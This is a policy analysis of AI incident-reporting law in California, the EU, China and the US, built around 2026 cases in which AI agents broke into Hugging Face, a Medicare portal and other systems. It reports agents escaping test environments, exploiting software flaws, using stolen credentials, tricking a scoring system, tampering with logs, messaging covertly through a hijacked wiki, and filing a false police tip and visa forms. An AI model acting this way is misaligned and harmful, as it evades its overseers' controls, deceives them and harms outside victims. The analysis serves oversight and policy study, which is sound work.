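Suppose a provider learns on March 1 that its model took part in a serious cybersecurity breach. Its initial report is due by March 6. If it files on that date, an update is due by April 3. If it resolves the incident on April 20, the final report is due by June 19. There is no deadline for resolving an incident, so in a difficult case the provider could file monthly updates for a year before the AI Office receives a final report.

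The reports must also contain far more than California's "short and plain statement". Signatories must describe the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective action and the root cause. They must also include patterns from their monitoring that seem connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. They do not have to report a near miss that is not connected to a serious incident.

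The Code also requires signatories to look for incidents outside their own logs, in media reports, research papers and incident databases. They must give users, downstream developers and third parties a clear way to report incidents. The hospital could therefore report its stolen passwords to the provider, but it would first have to suspect that an AI model had helped the thief.

On November 4, 2025, the Commission published a form for these reports. The form follows the Code's list of required information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. According to act legal, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is weaker than a safe harbor because it does not stop anyone from using the facts in the report against the company.

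Signing the Code of Practice changes how a provider demonstrates compliance with Article 55, but not whether the article applies. A signatory can rely on the Code, and the AI Office can assess the signatory against its commitments. Providers that do not sign may use other appropriate methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

A signatory to the Code that reports a serious injury on day 20 has missed its deadline by five days. A non-signatory that reports on the same day could argue that the delay was not "undue", but it would have to defend its whole method of tracking incidents without relying on the Code. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, but the Commission must take a company's commitments under it into account when setting a fine.

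Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. OpenAI accepted all of it, while in 2025 Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. However, in a comparison based on company documents up to October 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The companies may have had internal procedures, and OpenAI told the institute that it had incident response plans specific to AI safety.

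### Dates and penalties after the 2026 amendments

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the logging rules for high-risk systems but left the duties on the largest models in place.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Serious incidents, models released since August 2, 2025 (Article 55) | August 2, 2025 |
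| Serious incidents, older models (Article 55) | August 2, 2027 |
| Incident reports on high-risk systems (Article 73) | August 2, 2026 |
| Logs of systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | December 2, 2027 |
| Logs of high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | August 2, 2028 |

The third row is odd because artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2026 as the starting date for incident reports, even though the omnibus also postponed most of the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. A provider could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system, and so nothing to report, until December 2027. Even if that argument fails, providers may have to report incidents for more than a year before they are required to keep the logs that would explain them.

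The Commission had to wait a year before it could enforce the rules for the largest models. Its powers took effect on August 2, 2026, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to restrict or recall a model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with €20 billion in turnover is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

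Larger penalties do not help the Commission find incidents that companies do not report. In November 2026, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and where they had affected the EU (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). With complete reports, the Commission would already have known much of this. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the strictest obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

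The EU rules also leave the investigation largely to the company. GovAI notes that the rules do not require an independent external investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

### Is a break-in without physical harm a serious incident?

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, causing no deaths or infrastructure failures. OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an inquiry. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report it.

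*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says the definition arguably does not cover the attack, because the attack led to none of the four harms. It adds that the Commission's non-binding guidelines on general-purpose models treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), published in *Lawfare*, concludes that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

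The disagreement is mainly about whether guidance can add to a closed list. The act requires one of four harms, and "cybersecurity breach" is not among them. A company facing a fine would argue that neither non-binding guidelines nor a voluntary code can add a fifth harm. The Commission could reply that the definition includes indirect harm, and that many break-ins will fit one of the four. For example, an agent that copies patients' records may breach data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right, and an agent that destroys a company's servers may cause serious harm to property.

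The company's argument seems stronger when an intrusion damages nothing and takes nothing sensitive, but it makes a poor reporting rule. Two agents might escape in the same way, one into a patient database and the other onto an empty server. The failure of control is identical, but only the first clearly needs a report. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* makes a similar point about another OpenAI episode in which nothing was stolen, noting that there is no obvious deadline when a model does something nobody intended and no concrete harm follows.

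A signatory to the Code that does not report a serious cybersecurity breach breaks its five-day commitment, whatever the act's definition means. To fine it, however, the Commission would still have to show a breach of the act itself. A non-signatory has made no such commitment, so whether it must report under the act depends on the definition. Even for signatories, Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

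Unreleased models may fall outside Article 55. TNW reports that the article's duties apply once a provider places a model on the market. The act also excludes research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model it had never released.

The act defines real-world testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. That hardly describes an agent's escape onto another company's servers, though the agent is certainly in the real world. Recital 115 supports the Commission a little because it mentions incidents caused by the "development" of a model, but recitals only guide how courts read a law and cannot override its articles. If OpenAI's reading is right, EU law might not require a report of an accident that happens inside a laboratory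 before anyone outside knows the model exists.

### China's duty to report misuse

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on August 15, 2023, and apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Article 14 contains two reporting duties. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop producing and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. If a provider discovers a customer using its service for illegal activity, it must take measures ranging from warning the customer to closing the account, then keep the records and report to the authorities.

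The second duty covers flagged misuse even if no one has died or attempted to cause harm. In China, the man's three evenings of work on a password stealer would lead to a report as well as a ban once the provider discovered the work.

The older Deep Synthesis Provisions have applied to AI-generated text, images, audio and video since January 2023. They require providers to review users' inputs and the system's outputs, using software or people, and to keep network logs. Providers that find illegal or harmful material must save the records and make a "timely" report (in the Future of Life Institute's translation) to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and other departments. Providers must also verify users' real identities, so a report could include the man's name.

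Neither set of rules gives a deadline in hours or days for reporting misuse. China does set strict deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents, under CAC measures that took effect on November 1, 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a relatively serious incident, and most other network operators have four hours. They must file a closing report within 30 days of resolving the incident. These measures concern attacks on an operator's own network and data, so a chatbot company might have four hours to report the theft of its customer records but would only have to act promptly if a customer asked its chatbot for a password stealer.

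Retention rules are also uneven. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, the same minimum the EU sets for high-risk systems. China's rules on labeling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, set a six-month retention period for logs about users who request content without a visible label. But Article 14 of the Interim Measures does not state how long a provider must keep its records of misuse, and the term "network logs" does not necessarily cover the full text of a chat. The Interim Measures also forbid providers from unlawfully retaining inputs that identify a user. A cautious company could therefore keep times and account details for six months but delete the conversations sooner.

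The table below applies the California, EU and Chinese rules to invented cases. It leaves out other laws, such as those on cybersecurity incidents.

| Event | California | EU, largest models | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer gets a password stealer, and the provider bans him | No report | No report | Report |
| He uses it, and a patient dies | No report | Probably a report | Report |
| A customer tells a chatbot he will shoot a named person | No report | No report | Probably a report |
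| A released model escapes control and enters another company's server, harming nobody | No report, unless it deceived its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk | Disputed | Unclear, as no customer misused it |

The Chinese rules are the strictest on customers but, as the last row shows, not on everything. The Future of Life Institute describes Article 14 as a reporting system for "information-integrity compliance" that is not directly tied to catastrophic events. A rule written for illegal content and dishonest users is poorly suited to cases where the model itself misbehaves.

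The range of illegal content is also very wide. The Interim Measures prohibit content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity, so the rule that leads a provider to report a password thief can also lead it to report someone who asked for help with a political leaflet. This is a strong reason not to copy the rule as it stands. A country could still require providers to report misuse before harm occurs, but it would need to limit the duty to a short list of serious crimes and restrict how the authorities use the names.

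Little is publicly known about how Chinese providers use the system. For DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, the Future of Life Institute's comparison cites the legal duties but gives no examples of reports. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, told the institute that it had a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies about specific risks, such as biological or cyber threats, and had held at least one live emergency drill in the previous 12 months. These answers suggest that Z.ai could reach the authorities quickly in a crisis, but they do not show how many customers the company routinely reports.

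In June 2025 the CAC announced that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 items of illegal content. These figures do not show how many cases providers had reported themselves, or how quickly. Providers may also prefer to block more topics, so that their models produce less illegal content they would have to report.

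## Break-ins by AI agents in 2026 and who was told

In 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models went beyond their assigned tasks and entered or used other organizations' computer systems without permission. Nobody appears to have asked them to do this, and no injuries are known, so these are the kinds of cases in which US and EU law is least clear about what a company must report. The companies mostly decided for themselves whom to tell and when.

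### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. KQED reports that the company detected the intrusion in the week of July 13 and shut it down on its own. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, advised users to replace their access tokens. By then the company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not yet know whose model was behind it.

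The technical report that OpenAI released in August gives the provider's side:

- July 11 to 13: The agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- July 17: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, but only as a customer that wants to know whether the attack affected its own data.
- July 19: A monitoring alert leads OpenAI to investigate one of its own tests.
- July 20: OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, asks Hugging Face about them, and concludes that its agents were probably responsible. It tells Hugging Face the same day.
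- July 21: OpenAI tells the public.

OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office. Commission officials told Reuters on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before going public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI had made the connection only the day before its announcement, so it must have told the Office on July 20 or 21, though no one has published the date.

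OpenAI acted quickly once it knew of the breach. The EU's Code of Practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office, and OpenAI took about one. Most of the delay came in the eight days between the first compromise and the alert.

The details took much longer to come out. OpenAI's statement of July 21 gave no dates for the attack (OpenAI, 2026), and Hugging Face had said only that it happened over a weekend. On July 24, as AI executives demanded more information, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report but set no date for it. Hugging Face published its own post-mortem by July 28, and Fortune noted that this made the exact dates public. Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack because it had kept records of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions.

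OpenAI's full report came out on August 26, 36 days after its first statement. By then, about 700 agents were known to have attacked Hugging Face directly, whereas earlier accounts had suggested one or two (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything. For example, one service that the agents used appears in the technical report only as "Organization 1".

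### Which day counts as discovery?

Reporting deadlines usually run from discovery, and OpenAI's report contains several dates that a regulator might treat as the date of discovery. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating with each other and reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service.

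How long OpenAI took to tell Hugging Face about the break-in depends on which date counts as discovery. If it is the day OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, there was no delay. The delay was 15 days counting from July 5, 23 days from June 27, and about eight weeks from late May.

OpenAI has a good argument for the latest date. The break-in had not happened in June, so no one could have discovered it then. The staff saw near misses, which no state law requires a company to report.

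If California and New York required a report on the June 27 alert, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 12, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on June 30, 11 days before the compromise began. Even the earlier report might have changed little, because it would have described an internal test that OpenAI's staff thought harmless, and a state office would have had no particular reason to warn Hugging Face.

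Better monitoring would probably have helped more. OpenAI had programs that scan its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it did not run them on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the current version of these programs would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The company concedes that the early signals should have led to a faster response, and that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not understand what the agents' communications meant. It now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

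OpenAI made one prompt disclosure during this period. On July 6, a day after finding the compromised service, it told the software's supplier, JFrog, about the flaw OpenAI's agents had used. Security teams customarily report software flaws to the vendor, but there is no such custom for a model's unexpected behavior. OpenAI has complained that the industry lacks an established standard for disclosing such behavior, according to a Reuters report relayed by PYMNTS, a news site.

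### Testing the state definition

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in July 2026. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the facts then known with California's definition of a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the same event in 2027 would raise the same doubts about whether it met the definition, with less time to resolve them.

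Three of the definition's four categories require at least a bodily injury. With no one hurt, an event can qualify only under the fourth category, deception, and it must satisfy every part of that category.

One requirement is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena find it arguable whether this requirement was met. The agents got around restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. In July there was no public information on whether they had tried to hide their actions.

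In August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that the agents spent days trying to trick the test's scoring system into accepting cheated answers, and tried to tamper with logs. This looks more like deception. A lawyer for OpenAI could still reply that a scoring system is neither a control nor a monitor, and that the agents escaped their test environment by exploiting software flaws, without deceiving anyone. The escape subverted a control and the cheating was deceptive, but the law seems to require both in the same act.

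The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena think the case arguably meets this condition. OpenAI was testing in a closed environment whether its models could carry out cyberattacks, and as far as Arnold and Llerena know, it had not planned for an attack on a real company.

The last condition is that the episode demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes its possible failures more serious. An intrusion with limited financial damage and no injuries is far less severe than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. But OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible. After saying this publicly, it would find it awkward to tell a regulator that the risk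 had not materially increased.

The law's reporting deadline can also pass before the best evidence is public. If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, its report to California was due by August 4, 22 days before Greenblatt and the other investigators published the best evidence of deception on August 26. OpenAI had the logs all along, but it would have had to analyze them before it could report that evidence. Arnold and Llerena object that a company needs detailed information to decide whether an incident qualifies for reporting, which is the same information the report is meant to produce.

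Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in fell short of the reporting threshold, according to Mission Local. His office receives the reports, so its interpretation matters in practice, but a court could disagree. The state's attorney general has also subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents with its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The subpoena may give the state information that it did not receive in a report.

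A mandatory report would not have contained much in any case, since California requires only a few lines. Arnold and Llerena list questions that policymakers need answered, including how OpenAI detected the breach, how long that took, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and how soon it alerted the victim. Those few lines could have answered none of these, whereas OpenAI's voluntary report answers all of them at least in part.

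Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards. They do not insist on fast reporting and, like Wei and Heim, would accept a short first notice. Their strongest argument is that voluntary reporting gives companies an incentive to keep quiet, because those that publish details attract more scrutiny.

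### The outside investigation

OpenAI let outsiders examine the incident, though no law required it to. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day as OpenAI's own report, states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted.

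The investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which OpenAI's early statements had not mentioned. It also gave outsiders some reason to trust the company's account, because people with no stake in OpenAI's reputation had seen the records.

But OpenAI had a large say in what the investigators examined. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers June 26 to July 13, and Greenblatt adds that OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from July 7 to July 13. Both periods leave out the signs that staff saw in late May. The investigators were also studying the agents' behavior, not the company's response to warnings. So only OpenAI has publicly examined whether someone there should have raised the alarm in May or June.

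According to The Decoder, METR had already asked AI companies to log all incidents in which agents clearly act against their developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. With a regular process like this, a company would not have to decide after each embarrassing incident whether to invite outside investigators.

### The AI Office's inquiry

The EU heard about the break-in within a day or so, but its inquiry has moved slowly. On July 31, Commission officials told Reuters that they were in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic and might follow up more formally. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect two days later. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that by August 26 more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received information requests, the Commission's first regulatory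 step under the AI Act.

The EU then requested information about the break-ins themselves. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the EU was investigating both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews story, says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the questions concerned security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organizations in the EU.

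In early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of December 6, 138 days after OpenAI's public statement, it had not announced a formal case.

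A formal case might not settle whether OpenAI had to report the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A case on those grounds could leave the meaning of "serious incident" unclear. Legal experts also doubt that the act covers such research, given its research exemption, and Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points to a similar exemption for testing before release.

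Telling the AI Office about an incident is also different from filing a formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", though the AI Office knew about it and was in touch with the company. OpenAI did file a report on a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring to exchange messages. The Commission would not reveal when it received that report, according to TNW, so outsiders cannot judge whether it arrived "without undue delay". The Commission could let them check this by publishing the date of each filing while keeping the contents confidential.

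### The Medicare portal

OpenAI handled its next well-known case worse. It discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but waited a month before telling the Australian government. It then emailed a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. The exact dates of the breach, the discovery and the email are unknown. The episode was public by September 23, when Fortune published a story that Fischer and Presta cite.

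OpenAI apologized and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, it told the victim on the same day. This may be because Hugging Face had already announced the attack, which left OpenAI little opportunity to finish its own inquiry in private.

Even the "prompt" notice that OpenAI proposed to California in August could leave room for a month's delay like this one.

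The state laws probably would not have required a report of the portal breach either. Nothing published suggests an injury, so the case would again depend on whether the agent had deceived OpenAI. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition.

### Gemini and three companies

Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. They do not give the dates or say when Google told the three companies or any government.

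Unlike the other cases, this one involves a third party. The laboratory ran the test, so it may have known about the break-in before Google did. State laws require the developer to report, and the deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. If a laboratory takes three weeks to tell the developer, those three weeks do not count toward the deadline. A contract could require the laboratory to notify the developer immediately, but the state laws do not.

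### Anthropic's test models

On July 30, Anthropic announced that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. The Commission had heard about these incidents before the announcement. In October, Anthropic disclosed a second group of incidents, which included the visa applications and a false tip to the police.

The homicide tip went to the Philadelphia Police Department in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October, according to Hoefer. The police criticized the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. Most of that time had passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a shorter reporting deadline would have reduced the delay by only days. Regular checks of what test models send to outside websites might have caught the tip weeks earlier.

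Under the state definition, deception counts only if the model deceives its own developer, so sending false information to the police does not count. If officers acting on that information had injured someone, Anthropic might have had to report a loss of control, but only after the injury.

The gap between action and notice was longer for the visa applications. A test model submitted one application in May and 19 in August, according to a State Department official. Aydogan (2026) writes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that Anthropic told the department on October 8 and published a report the next day that did not name the systems affected. The public notice was therefore less specific than the notice to the government, and other agencies with online forms would have learned little from it. The disclosure prompted the White House to declare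 such reports mandatory for all AI companies.

### The lags compared

The table gives ranges where only the month of an event is known. In the Medicare portal, State Department and Philadelphia police cases, the victim was part of a government, so a single notice informed both the victim and the government.

| Event | Provider's discovery | First notice to the victim | First notice to a government | First public notice | Lag in days |
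|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 11–13 | July 19 (alert); July 20 (link to Hugging Face) | July 20 | By July 16, from Hugging Face to law enforcement; July 20 or 21, from OpenAI to the EU | July 16, from Hugging Face; July 21, from OpenAI | 9 from breach to OpenAI's notice to the victim; 10 to its public statement |
| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal, date unknown | Unknown | About a month after discovery | Same notice | By September 23 | About 30 from discovery to notice; unknown from breach |
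| Gemini at three companies, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Date unknown, after a newspaper asked | Nearly 60 to public notice |
| Anthropic's models at three organizations, date unknown | Late July | Unknown | Before the announcement of July 30, to the EU | July 30 | Unknown |
| Anthropic's model and the visa forms, May and August | Unknown | October 8 | Same notice | October 9 | 130–160 for the May form; 38–68 for the August forms |
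| Anthropic's model and the false police tip, July | Late September | Early October | Same notice | October 9 | 62–100 from tip to notice |

Six events are too few to give a useful average, and the lags do not all start from the same point. The Medicare lag is counted from discovery, so the time from breach to notice was longer than a month, perhaps much longer. The Hugging Face lag is the shortest in the table, but that is the only case in which the victim had already gone public.

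Because of the unknown entries, a reader cannot tell whether Google informed the three companies the next day or let them find out from a newspaper. The date of discovery is missing for half of the events, so it is unclear whether a company was slow to discover the break-in or to report it.

### What searches of old logs found

Some of these incidents came to light only because companies reviewed their old records. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs and found the three break-ins it reported on July 30, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). If each break-in took place in a single run, that is about one break-in per 47,000 runs. An auditor who read 1,000 random runs would have had about a 2% chance of seeing one, so a search for events this rare has to cover nearly every run.

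Even a search of that size did not find every incident. Anthropic's model had submitted the first visa application in May, more than two months before the July announcement, but the company did not disclose it until October. The first search either missed that test or did not cover it, perhaps because Anthropic was looking only at cybersecurity tests. A company's statement that it has reviewed its logs therefore means little unless the company also says which logs it reviewed and what it looked for.

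OpenAI similarly added to its account over time. On July 28 it reported that it had found no other activity as serious as the Hugging Face break-in, but that its models had used exposed passwords or keys to get into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. It promised to notify the services' owners directly. In August, based on a review of millions of training and test runs, OpenAI reported that agents had also used other people's Hugging Face credentials on May 13 and May 26. It found no evidence that the May 26 activity was connected to the July break-in. The public learned of the May 13 activity 105 days after it happened.

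The true number of break-ins is probably higher than the number made public. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents, across all the major AI companies, of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions. Many of these may have had no outside victim, since models often cheat on tests without leaving the test environment. Meta also had hacking incidents involving its models, according to Borak.

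These searches depended on retained records. If Anthropic had deleted its test records after 30 days, it could not have found an application from May in the autumn. None of the state laws would have prevented the deletion.

### Which incidents outsiders found first

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table that clearly detected an intrusion before the provider did. It had automated monitoring and specialist staff, and the attack was large. Hugging Face collected evidence that included an OpenAI hostname, but it could not name the attacker in its July 16 notice. Establishing what had happened required records from both companies.

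A newspaper's question led Google to publicly disclose the break-ins by Gemini, but there is no public account of who first noticed them.

In the other cases, according to the available accounts, the provider found the incident and then told the victim or the public. The Philadelphia police had the false tip for about two months before Anthropic told them where it came from. Nothing suggests that the State Department had identified the visa applications as the work of an AI model. An incomplete form or an anonymous tip looks much the same whether a person or a machine sent it, so victims will rarely be able to report such incidents themselves.

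This makes comparisons between companies unreliable. Anthropic has three rows in the table and Google has one, which may reflect how thoroughly each company searched its logs more than how its models behaved.

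## The White House demand and the bills before Congress

No U.S. federal law requires AI developers to report a model's dangerous behavior before it causes harm. The White House demanded such reports in October 2026, and members of Congress have drafted several bills that would require them.

### Duties that already apply

Some laws written for companies in general also cover AI incidents. The Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes the main ones. Under Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material, meaning important to investors. The disclosure must cover the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company's finances.

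This deadline depends on the company's own judgment. Suppose a company discovers a break-in on Monday, March 1, 2027, and concludes on Friday, March 12, that it is material. The filing is due on Thursday, March 18, 17 days after discovery.

The SEC rule covers only public companies (Anthropic became one in November 2026) and concerns attacks on a company's own systems and data. If a developer's agent breaks into another firm, the victim may have to file, but the developer may not have to unless the break-in also compromised its own systems.

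State breach-notification laws have a similar limit. All 50 states require companies to notify people, and sometimes regulators, when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. The duty falls on the company that suffered the breach. If the man with the password stealer gets into patients' records, the hospital has to tell its patients, but the provider whose model wrote the program does not.

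The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 gives companies in sectors such as energy, water and health care 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). This requirement begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and later postponed the final version to May 2026. It is unclear whether the rule is now in force. Even if it is, a hospital would mention an AI model in its report only if it knew that one had helped the attacker.

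The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against a company that deceives consumers by hiding known dangers, and the Justice Department could apply existing fraud and hacking laws to a developer that recklessly let its system commit a crime. Both agencies would be punishing conduct after the fact. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company that finds alarming behavior in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if there is no data breach, effect on investors, harm to consumers or industry-specific rule. Anthropic's stray visa applications closely match that situation.

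### What "not optional" means

On October 9, 2026, the day after Anthropic told the State Department about those applications, the leaders of a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, wrote to all AI companies: "This notification and remediation process is not optional." Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full text in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and noted that the administration's approach had until then been voluntary, at least in name.

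The demand is very broad. Companies must immediately disclose "incidents involving their models", repair any harm, and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. The leaders also told Anthropic to be fully transparent with the affected organizations and the public. Together, these requirements cover the government, the police, the victim and the public, and no state or EU rule covers all four.

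The statement is also vague, because it does not define an incident, set a deadline in hours or designate an office to receive reports. The leaders behind it warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September, and the statement leaves open whether Anthropic reported them too late. Curi and colleagues also note that it is unclear how the government would enforce the demand or penalize a company that ignored it.

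On its own, the statement probably has no legal force. A federal agency needs authority from Congress to impose a binding duty, and normally has to propose a rule and take public comments first. The statement cites no statute. It refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies, apparently the accord their chief executives signed in September. President Trump has called that accord "morally binding", as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

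A company would therefore not break the law just by ignoring the demand, but the government could still put pressure on it. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force, and the FTC could accuse a company of deception if it publicly promised to report incidents and then hid one. Prosecutors could pursue the incident itself. Agencies that buy the company's AI services could also switch to another supplier. These threats may be enough to make a large company report an incident that is likely to come out anyway. They are weaker against a company that nobody suspects, because officials have to learn of an incident before they can punish anyone for hiding it.

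### The move to a voluntary process

The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability", among other subjects. According to a White House account that Stan cites, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

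The task force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, to build a reporting system. The system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Including jailbreaks would extend reporting to some misuse by customers. If the man got his password stealer by jailbreaking the model, the government might want to hear about it even though the provider banned him.

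A day after the meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. Hoefer explains their central term, a "control incident", as an event in which an agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take, and compromises the policies, controls or security measures its operator set up to limit it or keep it under human oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. The practices also define a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

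Under this definition, the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal service, which staff found on July 5, was a control incident, though no state law required anyone to report it. The definition excludes cases in which an adversary directs the agent, for example by planting instructions in a web page, so it also excludes a customer's deliberate misuse.

Under the practices, companies should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, analyze the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system. They should also keep tamper-resistant logs, which matter because OpenAI's agents had tried to alter theirs. This is closer to a logging requirement than anything in the three state laws, but it is voluntary.

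In mid-November, about five weeks after reporting was described as "not optional", the task force changed its approach. It recommended that federal agencies limit AI companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months to encourage them to report critical incidents voluntarily, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent. Officials said that existing standards for regulatory action may be outdated and could discourage companies from sharing information.

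Michael was still working out reporting protocols with the companies, so they have an offer of protection but no system to report to yet. Each agency decides whether to follow the recommendation, and it does not bind private plaintiffs or the states. California's attorney general, for example, could still use a company's report against it. It is also unclear whether a report filed in the eleventh month would still be protected in the thirteenth.

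### Two House bills compared

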